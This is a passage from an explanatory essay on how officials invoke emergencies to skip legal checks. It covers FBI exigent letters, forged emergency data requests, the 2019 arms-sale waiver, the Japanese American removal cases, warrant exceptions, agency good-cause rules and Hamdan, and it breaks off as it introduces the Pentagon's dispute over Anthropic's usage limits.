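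As of early December 2026, Congress has not restored Section 702. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wants to attach it to the annual defense bill before the newly elected Congress meets in January. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) announced a letter opposing the plan from Demand Progress and 26 other groups. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, told Sledge in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) that he had never felt so close to real reform.

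Members are being asked to vote while some of the most important evidence is withheld from the public. Wyden (2026) told his colleagues in June that the FISA court's March 17 opinion described "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights, and that the administration had refused to release it. Himes had said in March that there had been no evidence of intentional abuse since the 2024 reforms. These statements could both be true if the abuses were unintentional, but the public cannot check whether they were. Because secrecy can hide a program's failures as easily as its successes, a lack of public examples of either calls for equal caution.

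The hurry to vote this year also has a reason unrelated to any threat. Himes supports a quick renewal because, as Baratta quotes him, "it's going to be a very different 702" if Congress waits until next year, when Democrats will control both chambers. The new Congress will have more than ten weeks before March 17, enough time to debate a warrant rule. Still, lawmakers passed two short extensions in April and then missed the June deadline, so supporters have some reason not to leave the vote until March.

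## Emergencies certified by the officials who invoke them

Officials who started surveillance under FISA's emergency provision still had to apply to a judge afterward. Some emergency powers have no such second step. Under self-certification, the official who wants to skip a check also decides whether there is an emergency, and often nobody outside the office reviews that decision.

In the best-documented example, an FBI headquarters unit used "exigent letters" from 2003 to 2006 to obtain telephone records. The letters cited an emergency and promised the legal paperwork later. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General first reported on them in March 2007. For its detailed 2010 report, *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters*, it interviewed 31 of the 32 people who had signed the letters.

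### The lawful ways to get phone records

The records listed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 forbids phone companies to give such records to the government, with a few exceptions. In terrorism and espionage investigations, the FBI could demand them with a national security letter, which does not require a judge's approval. A senior FBI official had to certify that the records were relevant to an authorized investigation. FBI policy required approval from the agent's supervisor, an assistant special agent in charge, the field office's chief lawyer and the special agent in charge, who signed the letter.

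The law allowed a quicker route in real emergencies. A phone company could voluntarily hand over records if it reasonably believed that someone was in immediate danger of death or serious injury, so the fastest lawful route took about as long as explaining the danger to the company.

Agents who used exigent letters were avoiding an internal FBI check, even though the law offered a faster route for matters of life and death.

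### How an exigent letter worked

After the September 11 attacks, a phone company analyst in the FBI's New York office looked up records for agents on the spot. Prosecutors had desks there too, so agents could quickly get a grand jury subpoena before asking for records. After the prosecutors moved out, an FBI supervisor signed the first exigent letter in November 2002 as a placeholder for a subpoena, and the New York agents did send the subpoenas afterward.

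Some of those agents helped set up the Communications Analysis Unit at FBI headquarters and brought the letter with them. Phone records often arrived on paper and staff had to retype them, which caused a real delay. The FBI paid three phone companies to post employees in the unit's office with direct access to company databases. This removed the delay but did not change the legal requirements.

A field office or another headquarters unit would send the unit a phone number. An agent in the unit then gave a letter to a phone company employee, who sat in the same room and looked up the calls. The standard letter cited "exigent circumstances" and stated that subpoenas "have been submitted to the U.S. Attorney's Office". No supervisor had to approve it, nobody had to write down what the emergency was, and the unit did not keep copies. One company's analyst put an icon on his computer desktop that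 produced the letter, so that agents only had to sign it, which they sometimes did after they already had the records.

The unit issued at least 722 of these letters between March 2003 and November 2006. Fifteen supervisory agents signed 706 of them, and three of those agents signed nearly half. None of the signers had the authority to sign a national security letter. Other FBI offices issued another 76. Fine (2010) told Congress in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* that the unit's letters covered more than 2,000 different phone numbers.

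### How often there was an emergency

Nobody knows how many of the letters concerned real emergencies, because the unit did not record the reasons. Some clearly did, since the unit used them in investigations of kidnappings, bomb threats and a plot to set off explosives, which one phone company employee heard "could be the next 9/11".

In another major operation, the unit requested records for hundreds of numbers linked to a terrorist who was already dead. The FBI supervisors in charge of the operation said the circumstances were not exigent. During a leak investigation, an agent signed a letter requesting the phone records of *Washington Post* and *New York Times* reporters, although the agent running that investigation had not told him of any emergency. The reporters' records stayed in an FBI database for more than three years.

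The claim about subpoenas was easier to check, and according to Fine it was false in most cases. Several signers knew this at the time. When the FBI did send legal papers later, they were usually national security letters, which do not go through a prosecutor's office.

The FBI later spent more than two years deciding which records it could keep. It sorted the 2,222 phone numbers that appeared only in exigent letters as follows.

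| Result of the FBI's review | Phone numbers |
|---|---|
| Kept because the FBI found a valid legal demand, issued before or after the request | 865 |
| Kept after a new national security letter from an open investigation | 765 |
| Kept because the circumstances would have met the legal test for an emergency | 57 |
| Deleted | 404 |
| No records found in FBI databases | 131 |

The 57 requests, or 3 percent, that passed the emergency test may not be all the urgent ones, because reviewers applied the test only when they could not justify keeping the records in another way. The FBI said that many more requests had been urgent. A fairer comparison is between the 57 and the 404 requests whose records the FBI deleted. About one in eight of these combined requests passed, and even this figure may be too low, because the unit kept such poor records that it may have been unable to prove some real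 emergencies.

### How the practice became routine

Glenn Rogers, the unit's first permanent chief, said he learned of the letters in May 2003 from a phone company analyst, who told him that lawyers had approved them. Rogers did not ask which lawyers, and the investigators never found out who had approved the first letters. New agents learned the practice from older ones. Three of them said that when they raised concerns, Rogers told them to carry on, though he did not remember this. The phone companies' employees assumed that the FBI knew what it was doing, and one said "it wasn't my place to police the police".

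Each side relied on the other to have checked. One company's employee did refuse a letter on his second day in the unit, in September 2004, but his supervisor told him to accept it and make sure the legal papers followed.

The unit often did not send the companies the papers. By January 2005, two of the three companies were waiting for papers on 188 numbers, about two-thirds of those the unit had asked them about in 2004. The unit built a database to track the papers it owed. The analyst in charge told her colleagues it was "a way for us to cover ourselves in case anyone starts asking questions". They found it too cumbersome, and she gave up on it within months.

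FBI lawyers knew about the exigent letters by December 2004. They told the unit to save them for real emergencies and to send national security letters promptly afterward, but the law did not allow the FBI to make a request legal retroactively. One lawyer arranged for two colleagues and a paralegal to help the unit, and said they could prepare a national security letter in a day or two. Months later the unit had not asked them for anything, partly out of confusion, since at least one of the lawyers was waiting for the FBI to adopt a related plan first. Still, when no life was in danger, a day or two is a reasonable estimate of the time an exigent letter saved.

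In 2006, senior counterterrorism officials signed 11 "blanket" national security letters to cover old requests. None of the letters disclosed that the FBI already had the records, in some cases for more than three years.

The number of exigent letters rose from 70 in 2003 to 323 in 2004, then fell to 294 in 2005 and 35 in 2006. The fall followed a lawyer's warning in April 2005 that the unit should not presume every request was an emergency. Agents also requested records on more than 3,500 numbers without an exigent letter, by email, by phone, in person or on sticky notes. They also asked for "sneak peeks", in which a company employee described the records or let an agent read them on his screen. One employee estimated that he had answered about 300 such requests, nearly half of the requests he received from the unit.

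### The FBI's explanation and the reforms

The agents who signed letters they knew to be inaccurate said they thought someone else had approved the wording, or that they had no power to change a practice they had inherited. One said his overriding fear was that "something would blow up in the U.S." if he was slow. The investigators found these excuses unpersuasive but concluded that the unit had typically been pursuing terrorists and was not trying to get records it knew it had no right to. Federal prosecutors declined to charge anyone.

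When the first report came out, the FBI's *Response to DOJ Inspector General's Report* (2007) called national security letters "an indispensable investigative tool". That may be so, but the FBI used exigent letters in place of them. The FBI's better argument was that the law on voluntary disclosure in emergencies might have covered many of the requests.

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General accepted that the emergency disclosure law might have covered some of the exigent letter requests, but the officials who knew the practice best said they had not relied on that law at the time. Rogers had used a different letter for emergency disclosures. When investigators asked him whether an exigent letter required a threat of death or serious injury, he answered "No, no" and explained that it was for fast-moving events that needed immediate attention. Whether the law applied also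 depended on what the phone companies believed, and their employees usually knew nothing about the case.

The FBI banned the letters in March 2007. Its new rules require a senior official to approve any emergency request and agents to describe the emergency in writing. The FBI trained its staff, and by January 2008 the phone company employees had moved out of its offices. FBI officials said the companies could still respond quickly in an emergency, which suggests that the FBI could have documented its earlier requests without slowing them down.

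### Why unchecked claims multiply

Suppose a unit handles 100 requests for phone records a month, and in ten of them someone's life is in danger. If agents mark only those ten "exigent", the phone company knows which requests to answer first. But an agent can save a day or two by marking an ordinary request "exigent" too, and he risks nothing if nobody reviews the letters. Once every agent does this, only one "exigent" letter in ten concerns a life in danger, and the company cannot tell which, so the people in the ten real emergencies have the most to lose.

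The meaning of "exigent" can shift, without any agent lying, from a threat to someone's life to an important case, and then to a request from a senior official. Agents in the unit gave investigators all three definitions.

A small extra step might slow the drift. In October 2006, the company whose employee had once refused a letter began stamping the legal definition of an emergency on each letter, and would not release records until an agent initialed the stamp. The unit sent that company only 13 more letters before the practice ended. The inspector general was already investigating, so this doesn't show that the stamp worked. But initialing it took agents a few seconds and made each of them personally responsible for a specific claim.

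### Forged emergency requests

Criminals can use the same exception if they can pass for police officers. Police forces send technology companies "emergency data requests" when they say there is no time to get a court order, for instance because a child is missing or a user is threatening suicide. Since 2006, American law has let a company release customer records if it believes in good faith that such an emergency exists. In guidance from 2007, the FBI advised that this belief could rest entirely on a statement from the FBI. No judge sees the request before or after the release, so a forgery may never be discovered.

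A forger who breaks into a police email account can send a request from a genuine address. Bloomberg News reported in March 2022 that Apple and Meta had handed over customers' home addresses and phone numbers the previous year in response to forged requests. In November 2024 the FBI warned companies that criminals were using stolen government email accounts in this way, and that discussion of the method on criminal forums had increased. It added that the criminals were exploiting the pressure to respond quickly.

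A company could check a request by calling the police station on a number it already has. That takes a few minutes, which is a short delay for almost any request but could matter in a kidnapping. Companies that get thousands of requests also need staff to make the calls at night. As with the exigent letters, every false request makes it harder to answer the real ones quickly.

### The arms sales of May 2019

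American law requires the State Department to notify Congress of large arms sales before they go ahead. The notice period is 30 days for most countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The president can waive it by certifying an emergency, and he has delegated this power to the secretary of state. By custom, the department also consults congressional committees informally before giving formal notice, and it usually waits if a member objects, or "places a hold."

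On May 23, 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo certified an emergency, citing threats from Iran, and waived congressional review of 22 arms transfers worth about $8.1 billion. Almost all were for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Members of Congress had placed holds on 15 of the 22, six of them for more than a year, mainly because Saudi-led airstrikes in Yemen were killing civilians.

The State Department's inspector general reviewed the decision. The department redacted parts of the public report, but Engel (2020), the Democratic chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sent his colleagues the full main report. According to its timeline, Pompeo had asked his staff for ways to proceed with the blocked sales, and on April 3 they suggested declaring an emergency. On May 4 he told them to have the certification finished by May 24.

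If the department had formally notified Congress on April 3, the 30 days would have ended on May 3, the day before Pompeo gave that instruction. If it had given notice on May 4, the 30 days would have ended on June 3, only 11 days after he signed. The department can legally give formal notice despite a hold. Officials told the inspector general that the threat from Iran had increased around May 23, which may explain the final timing, but they had been preparing the declaration for weeks.

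The delivery dates make the claimed urgency harder to understand. When the inspector general's staff reviewed the sales, between October and December 2019, the buyers had received everything in only four of the 22 cases. The department expected deliveries in five others to begin in 2020 or later. Of the package's $3.9 billion in sales managed by the Pentagon, only $20 million worth had taken effect, and one buyer had turned down the offer.

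Pompeo's defenders could reply that weapons take a long time to build, so an earlier start means an earlier delivery. That is true of nearly every arms sale, though, and would justify waiving the notice period each time. They could also point out that the threat was real. In September 2019 an attack that Washington blamed on Iran hit a Saudi plant and cut world oil output by 5 percent. Precision-guided bombs, the weapons that worried Congress most, were among the first items to arrive, so the weeks saved may have mattered for a few of the sales.

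The 30-day congressional review might not have stopped the sales. After the declaration, Congress passed three bills to block them, but President Trump vetoed all three and the Senate failed to override him. The declaration probably let Pompeo avoid a public fight before the sales went through and bypass the custom of waiting for objectors to lift their holds.

The inspector general found that Pompeo's emergency certification was lawful and that he had submitted the right documents. But the law does not define an emergency, and the inspector general did not consider whether there had been one. The inspector general also faulted the department for not fully assessing the risk to civilians (Axios, *IG report*, 2020). *Pompeo says 'full' vindication, but watchdog report finds fault* (Finnegan, 2020) disputed Pompeo's claim that the report had cleared him completely.

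### Later declarations

Lawmakers feared in 2019 that emergency declarations would become a habit. Presidents had made three before then, according to the report Engel circulated. Secretaries of state have since made at least five, counting Pompeo's.

The Biden administration bypassed Congress twice in December 2023 to sell weapons to Israel. PBS News' *The Biden administration once again bypasses Congress on an emergency weapons sale* (2023) still described such decisions as rare. In March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed a declaration to speed about $4 billion in military aid to Israel. The Trump administration later bypassed Congress again to sell Israel more than 20,000 bombs for about $650 million, according to Up To Date Daily's *Deterrence Or Drift*, which cites Reuters for the bomb sale.

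Israel was at war during these sales, so the increase may partly reflect more real emergencies. The notice period for Israel is also only 15 days, so a waiver saves less time but is also less necessary. An emergency declaration is harder to issue than an exigent letter because the secretary has to give Congress a detailed justification, which critics can attack the same day. Administrations of both parties have used the power despite this publicity, perhaps because Congress can overturn a declaration only with enough votes to override a veto.

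A $2.8 billion sale of heavy bombs to Israel may soon provide the next test. The top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee said in September 2026 that he would block it, according to ABC News' *Top Democrat places hold on Trump administration's plan to sell heavy bombs* (2026), but an emergency declaration would let the administration proceed without waiting for him. In November, Somin's *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026) urged Congress to start limiting the president's emergency powers more generally.

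## How courts test claims that there was no time

Judges sometimes have to decide, long after the event, whether an official really had no time for a warrant or a hearing. In the best-known American case, the Supreme Court got this badly wrong. In 1942 the US Army removed about 112,000 people of Japanese ancestry, some 70,000 of them American citizens, from the West Coast without individual hearings. The government told the Court there had been no time to separate the loyal from the disloyal, and the Court accepted this. But the general who ordered the removal had written that time was not the reason.

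### The removal from the West Coast

In February 1942, ten weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt authorized the secretary of war and his commanders to exclude anyone from designated military areas. Lieutenant General John DeWitt, who commanded the Army on the West Coast, imposed a night curfew on German and Italian citizens and on everyone of Japanese ancestry, including American citizens. He also began ordering people of Japanese ancestry to leave, one district at a time. They had to report to a control station, and the Army sent them to camps.

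Gordon Hirabayashi, a 24-year-old student born in Seattle, refused to obey either order and turned himself in to the FBI. An agent told him he would face no charges if he registered at the control station, but he refused for reasons of conscience. A jury convicted him on both counts. In June 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his sentence but ruled only on the curfew.

The government argued in its brief that the Japanese American population included an unknown number of dangerous people, so the Army had to deal with the whole group "at once". Solicitor General Charles Fahy, who represented the government before the Supreme Court, added that he did not object to loyalty hearings in principle, but that the "unique and pressing circumstances" had ruled them out. Chief Justice Harlan Stone wrote that the Court could not reject the military's judgment that nobody could identify the disloyal "precisely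 and quickly".

The government claimed that a Japanese attack might come before hearings could be completed. The Court did not ask for an estimate of how soon an attack might come or how long hearings would take.

### How the Army's reason changed

DeWitt explained his orders in a report he sent to Washington in April 1943, about a year after he began issuing them. In *Hirabayashi v. United States* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington used the Army's own messages to reconstruct what happened to the report.

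In the original version, DeWitt wrote that it was impossible to safely tell the loyal from the disloyal. It was "not that there was insufficient time" to decide, because no amount of time would have helped. He had said the same by telephone in January, when he told another general that there was no such thing as a loyal Japanese. Given that belief, he would have refused even very short hearings.

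John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, thought it unwise for the report to say that the exclusion must last for the whole war. He also objected to the claim that loyalty was impossible to determine no matter how long the Army took. He did not object to saying that time was of the essence. DeWitt at first answered that he would not change the report "in any respect whatsoever", but in early May he gave in.

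The War Department listed 55 changes to DeWitt's report. One deleted the sentence denying that time had been short, and another added a statement that the loyalties of the Japanese Americans "were unknown, and time was of the essence". The new version was dated June 5, 1943, 16 days before the Supreme Court ruled against Hirabayashi. The Army recalled the earlier copies, and on June 29 a member of DeWitt's command certified that he had witnessed the burning of the proofs and drafts.

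The lawyers who told the Court there had been no time did not know what DeWitt had written in his report. Edward Ennis, who was in charge of the government's brief, had asked for the report but received only a few selected pages. He testified decades later that making the argument would have been "very dangerous" if he had known what DeWitt had written.

McCloy may also have been sincere. In January 1943 he told DeWitt that they had removed people because "we thought the front was immediate" and could not sort them out immediately. But the decision had been DeWitt's. The War Department replaced his reason with one its own officials found easier to defend, and the people making that argument believed it by the time it reached the Supreme Court.

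### What the courts did with the discovery

In late 1982 Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga, a researcher for a federal commission studying the removal, noticed a copy of the report on an archivist's desk and saw that its wording differed from the published version's. According to Densho Encyclopedia's *Final Report, Japanese Evacuation from the West Coast, 1942 (book)*, she had also found records showing that an earlier version existed and how it came to be changed. At the same time, the legal scholar Peter Irons was searching the archives to research a book about the wartime cases.

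In 1944, the Supreme Court upheld Fred Korematsu's conviction for staying in the forbidden area. He and Hirabayashi went back to court in 1983 to ask for a writ of coram nobis, a rare order that lets a judge correct a fundamental error of fact after someone has served a sentence.

Korematsu won first, on evidence other than the altered passage about time. In *Korematsu v. U.S.* (1984), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had withheld Navy, Justice Department and Federal Communications Commission reports that contradicted DeWitt. Justice Department lawyers had drafted a footnote warning the Supreme Court that DeWitt's claims about illegal radio transmitters and signals to ships conflicted with the department's information, but the warning disappeared after several revisions. Judge Marilyn Patel did not decide whether full disclosure would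 have changed the result. The government had not contested the facts but refused to admit error.

The altered passage was central to Hirabayashi's case. After hearing witnesses, Judge Donald Voorhees found that DeWitt had acted because he thought loyalty was impossible to determine, while the government had defended him by arguing that there was not enough time. Voorhees reasoned that if the Supreme Court had known the general thought hearings could not work, it would have had no reason to defer to him on that question, because judges routinely decide whether people are telling the truth. He added that the government could have cleared tens of thousands of infants, schoolchildren, housewives and elderly people with very little effort.

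He vacated the conviction for failing to report but not the curfew conviction. In *Hirabayashi v. US* (1987), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated both. By then the government agreed that DeWitt had acted on racist views and had made no military judgment about time, but it argued that the Supreme Court should have realized this in 1943 from the material before it. The appeals court replied that this material was mostly a newspaper clipping, and that the government had been in a much better position than Hirabayashi to know DeWitt's reasons.

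### Justice Murphy's calendar

Justice Frank Murphy dissented in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Korematsu v. United States* (1944) without the missing report, since he had only the altered version. He wrote that the legal test was whether the danger was so "immediate, imminent, and impending" that it left no time for ordinary constitutional procedures.

He then checked the dates. The Army issued its first exclusion order nearly four months after Pearl Harbor, issued its last after nearly eight months, and removed the last person after almost eleven. "Leisure and deliberation seem to have been more of the essence than speed," he wrote, mocking the phrase the War Department had inserted.

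Murphy also gave an example of how long hearings take. Soon after the war began in 1939, Britain set up 112 tribunals, which examined about 74,000 German and Austrian citizens living there in six months. The tribunals freed about 64,000 from internment and any special restrictions, and interned only 2,000. Each tribunal heard about 660 cases on average, or roughly five each working day. At the same pace, 112 American tribunals could have heard all 112,000 people in about nine months and the 70,000 citizens in less than six.

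Nine months would have been too long for an official who expected a Japanese landing that spring, and Murphy accepted that the fear of invasion was real. But the government could have set up more tribunals, started with people living near naval bases, and kept the curfew during the hearings. It was already holding individual hearings for Germans and Italians. People whom the Army did not remove until the autumn could have had hearings before then.

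Murphy's figures make the British record look more reassuring than it was. After Germany overran France in 1940, Britain interned thousands of people its tribunals had cleared, though it later released most of them. The tribunals show that individual hearings were feasible on this scale, but the hearings could not stop a frightened government from ignoring their results.

Justice Robert Jackson, who also dissented, doubted that courts could test a military claim at all. He complained that the majority had to accept DeWitt's unsworn, self-serving statement without any cross-examination. FindLaw's *Korematsu v. United States Case Summary* quotes his warning that the decision would lie about "like a loaded weapon" for any official with a "plausible claim of an urgent need". In effect, the majority's deference had let DeWitt decide for himself whether there was an emergency. In 2018 the Supreme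 Court said that *Korematsu* had been gravely wrong the day it was decided.

### When police may search without a warrant

Judges usually expect more evidence from a police officer than the wartime Court expected from DeWitt. Under the doctrine of exigent circumstances, police who have no time to get a warrant may enter a burning building, help an injured person, chase a fleeing suspect into a house or stop someone from destroying evidence. The prosecution must prove the emergency, and the court considers all the circumstances as they would have appeared to a reasonable officer at the time.

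The exception lets police act without waiting for a judge, but it does not change the standard of proof. Police chasing an armed robber still need probable cause to believe that he entered the house. Hayden's phrase "hot pursuit" therefore fits the speed of the post-2001 program but not its lower standard for starting surveillance.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013) shows how courts test a claim of urgency when evidence really is disappearing. At 2:08 one morning, a Missouri officer stopped Tyler McNeely for speeding and crossing the center line. McNeely refused a breath test, so the officer took him to a hospital, where a technician drew his blood without his consent at about 2:35. The officer had not tried to get a warrant, although he had used the county's standard warrant forms before and said they were readily available.

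In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), the state argued that every drunk-driving arrest is an emergency that justifies a blood test without a warrant, because the body is constantly breaking down alcohol. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument. It held that police must get a warrant if they can reasonably do so without significantly undermining the test, and that courts must decide case by case whether there was an emergency.

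McNeely would probably still have tested well over the legal limit if police had waited for a warrant. His blood alcohol was 0.154 percent, the limit was 0.08, and a typical person's level falls by 0.015 to 0.02 percentage points an hour. Another officer testified that a warrant usually took between 90 minutes and two hours. After two more hours, McNeely's level would probably have been about 0.11 or 0.12, and experts can estimate an earlier level from a later one. The delay could still have mattered in the many states that impose heavier penalties at 0.15, because he would have dropped below that level in about a quarter of an hour.

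Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for three justices, wanted a simpler rule. Officers usually have to drive a suspect to a hospital and wait for someone to draw blood. He would require a warrant if they could get one in that time, and let them have the blood drawn without one if they reasonably believed they could not. This is very close to comparing the time available with the time the fastest lawful route would take.

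Other justices worried that such a rule would give states less reason to issue warrants faster, because a slow system would excuse more warrantless searches. Roberts thought this implausible, since police need quick warrants in many other kinds of cases. The worry still makes sense for an agency that controls its own paperwork, because the agency gains more freedom by staying slow if a court accepts whatever delay is built into its procedures.

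### How long a warrant takes now

By 2013 most states let police apply for a warrant by telephone, email or video, and the Court said this was relevant to whether an officer had time to get one. Utah has some of the best figures because its electronic system records when an officer submits an application and when a judge opens and approves it. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) reported on the early data. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, analyzed more than 33,000 applications submitted over three years. The state's judiciary disputed their conclusions, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026).

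| Source of the figure | Period measured | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's testimony in *McNeely* | Arrest to warrant | 90 minutes to 2 hours |
| The Salt Lake Tribune, Utah warrants in 2016 | Submission to approval | Half took 10 minutes or less |
| De Figueiredo and colleagues | Judge's review | Median of 3 minutes |
| Utah judiciary, reported by KSL NewsRadio | Judge's review | Average of about 12 minutes |

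The last two figures conflict less than they appear to, because a few very long reviews can raise an average without changing the median, the time that half the reviews fall below. The judiciary also said that the researchers' data contained errors, so the true median may be higher than three minutes. Either way, the judge's part is short, but none of the three Utah figures includes the time an officer spends writing the application.

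Before the electronic system, a Utah officer could spend hours traveling to get a judge's signature. The judge's reading was probably never the main delay. In a 1985 study cited by de Figueiredo and colleagues, the median decision time across 84 observed warrant proceedings was two minutes and 12 seconds.

These speeds make it much harder for police to claim they had no time, at least where judges are on call and the facts are simple. They also raise doubts about how much protection a warrant gives. Utah judges eventually approved 98 percent of applications and spent a minute or less on one in ten. The researchers concluded that judges often did not read applications carefully or in full.

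Even a hasty review helps, because the officer has to swear to her reasons before the search. She cannot easily replace them a year later with ones that sound better in court, the way the War Department replaced DeWitt's.

The Utah figures show how much of the delay a government can remove without lowering the standard of proof. But ordinary police warrants are usually simpler than FISA applications, so the FISA court may not have been able to work at the same speed in 2001.

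Courts are more willing to accept a general prediction of delay when the search is for foreign intelligence. In 2008 the appeals court above the FISA court rejected Yahoo's challenge to warrantless surveillance of people believed to be abroad, reasoning that a warrant requirement would probably hinder the collection of "time-sensitive information". It did not require the government to prove that a warrant would have come too late in any particular case. Judge Leon later required such proof when he considered phone records in *Klayman*.

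### Emergencies that police create

An officer can also cause the emergency she cites. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kentucky v. King* (2011). Police in Lexington followed a man into an apartment building after he sold crack cocaine, then lost sight of him. They smelled marijuana at one of two doors, banged on it as loudly as they could and shouted "police". They heard people moving inside, concluded that someone was destroying drugs, and kicked in the door. It was the wrong apartment, but they found Hollis King with marijuana and cocaine.

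King argued that police had created the emergency by knocking. The Court ruled, with one dissent, that this did not matter as long as the police had not violated the Fourth Amendment or threatened to. Knocking alone does neither, because anyone may knock on a door and the people inside do not have to open it.

The Court rejected several stricter tests that lower courts had used. It does not matter whether the officers meant to avoid getting a warrant, could have foreseen the emergency, or already had enough evidence for a warrant and enough time to see a judge. The Court reasoned that police may want to talk to the occupants, ask for consent, or gather more evidence before applying for a warrant, and that an officer in a hallway cannot easily predict how a stranger will react to a knock.

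Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in dissent that police could now knock, listen and break the door down, "nevermind that they had ample time to obtain a warrant". She would have required the emergency to exist before the police arrived.

Her rule would catch more cases in which police created the urgency themselves. Under the majority's rule, an officer can plan to avoid asking a judge for a warrant and still win if each step she took was lawful. But the majority kept the requirement of a real emergency. It sent the case back to Kentucky without deciding whether the noises were enough to show that anyone was destroying evidence, and in 2012 the Kentucky Supreme Court ruled that the prosecution had not proved it.

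The majority's reasons apply much less well to an agency that has months to plan. In regulation and government purchasing, the law treats an agency's own delay more harshly.

### Regulations issued without public comment

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency usually has to publish a proposed regulation and consider public comments before adopting it. It can skip this procedure for "good cause", meaning the procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The agency must state its reasons when it issues the regulation, so a court can check them.

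Courts generally refuse to accept urgency that an agency has caused by waiting. In 2018 a federal appeals court in New York considered a regulation that indefinitely postponed higher fines for carmakers whose vehicles used too much fuel. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration said it had no time for public comment because the higher fines were about to take effect, but it had known the date for months and had already postponed it several times. The court said that an agency's own delay cannot create good cause for skipping public comment, because any agency could then avoid comment by waiting until just before a deadline and declaring an emergency.

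A real crisis does not excuse an agency's long delay in acting. In October 2020 the Trump administration raised the minimum wages for certain skilled foreign workers without first taking public comments, and cited pandemic unemployment as the reason. A federal judge in California set the regulation aside that December. Unemployment had jumped in the spring, more than six months before the regulation came out, and a comment period often lasts only 30 or 60 days.

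Courts accept that agencies need some time to write a regulation. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court let the government require vaccination for health care workers without taking comments first. The agency had spent two months preparing the 73-page regulation, but the Court did not think this undermined the agency's claim that it needed to act before winter.

An agency also needs evidence that waiting would do harm. In September 2025 the Transportation Department issued an emergency regulation that barred many immigrants from holding commercial driver's licenses, citing several fatal crashes. A federal appeals court in Washington suspended it that November, saying the department had probably not followed the proper procedure and had not adequately explained how the regulation would improve safety. By the department's own figures, these drivers held about 5 percent of commercial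 licenses but were involved in about 0.2 percent of fatal crashes.

National security weakens this test in two ways. The act exempts regulations involving a "military or foreign affairs function" from public comment, even when they are not urgent. Judges also tend to be more lenient about delay when an agency cites terrorism. Without first taking comments, the government adopted a procedure in January 2003 for revoking the licenses of pilots it considered security threats. A federal appeals court accepted the threat of further attacks as good cause in 2004, although the regulation had come out 16 months after September 11, which was enough time for several comment periods. The government could reply that it had needed some of that time to understand the threat, but a court seems unlikely to accept a 16-month delay from an agency that regulates fuel economy.

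### Purchases without competition

Federal agencies normally have to let companies compete for contracts. An agency can limit competition when its need is so unusual and compelling that delay would seriously injure the government, as when a storm has destroyed a military hospital. It must still ask as many companies for offers as is practicable. It must also justify its decision in writing, but it may do so after signing the contract if doing so first would cause unreasonable delay. This resembles an emergency authorization under FISA, except that the agency approves its own justification.

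Congress also explicitly barred agencies from avoiding competition because of a "lack of advance planning". For civilian agencies, the rule is in section 3304(e)(5) of title 41 of the US Code, and a parallel statute covers the military. Contracting officers have long known it as section 6.301(c) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing manual. The government began rewriting the manual in 2025 and renumbered this part, so the statute is now the safer citation.

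The rule applies in wartime too. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which hears complaints from losing bidders, upheld protests against a contract for bilingual advisers in Iraq that the Air Force had awarded without competition. It found that the urgency resulted from the military's own failure to plan. The need for advisers was probably real, but the agency could have met it with a short contract while it held a competition. That approach is sensible because the people who need help get it and the agency does not benefit from its delay. Purchasing law also has separate national security exceptions, and courts had to consider one in 2026 when the Pentagon excluded the AI developer Anthropic.

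The planning rule is hard to enforce. A competitor has to learn about the contract and complain in time, and the agency has most of the evidence about when it first knew of the need. By the time anyone rules on the complaint, the contractor may have finished much of the work.

### Whether ordinary trials were impracticable

In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Supreme Court examined a wartime president's claim of necessity. Salim Hamdan, a Yemeni who had been Osama bin Laden's driver, was captured in Afghanistan in November 2001 and held at Guantánamo Bay. President Bush wanted to try him before a military commission. The commission could exclude him from parts of his trial and rely on unsworn statements and on evidence he was not allowed to see.

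Congress had required the rules for military trials to be uniform "insofar as practicable". The government therefore had to follow the rules of a court-martial, the ordinary trial for American soldiers, unless there was a practical reason it could not. Bush had formally found that the danger of terrorism made the rules of civilian courts impracticable, but he had made no such finding about court-martial rules.

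The Court ruled against the government by five votes to three. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that nothing in the record showed that court-martial rules would be impracticable. The government had not, for example, pointed to any difficulty in obtaining sworn evidence. The Court accepted that terrorism was dangerous but could not see why the danger required different rules for Hamdan's trial. DeWitt's lawyers had made a similar unsupported inference, from a real threat of invasion to the claim that hearings were impossible, and the wartime Court did not challenge it.

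Stevens and three other justices also wrote that any urgent need for a judgment was "utterly belied by the record". Armies had traditionally used military commissions to deal quickly with enemies caught breaking the laws of war on the battlefield, where an ordinary trial might have to wait. Hamdan had been in custody for more than two years before the government charged him.

Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, thought the Court should have deferred much more to the president's judgment about how to fight a war. The majority did leave room for deference. It was willing to assume that Bush was right about civilian courts, and it suggested that a formal finding about court-martial rules would have carried some weight. A more carefully written order might therefore have survived this part of the test, even if the reasons behind it were no better.

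Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out that the president could ask Congress for the authority he wanted. Bush did, and signed the Military Commissions Act less than four months after the ruling. If he had asked when he first ordered the commissions in November 2001, he would probably have had a law long before anyone charged Hamdan.

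## The missile-attack argument for military AI without usage limits

In early 2026 the Pentagon claimed urgency in objecting to the terms of a private contract. Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude, let the military use the model for most purposes but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Officials asked whether the military would have to call the company first if a missile were already flying toward the United States.

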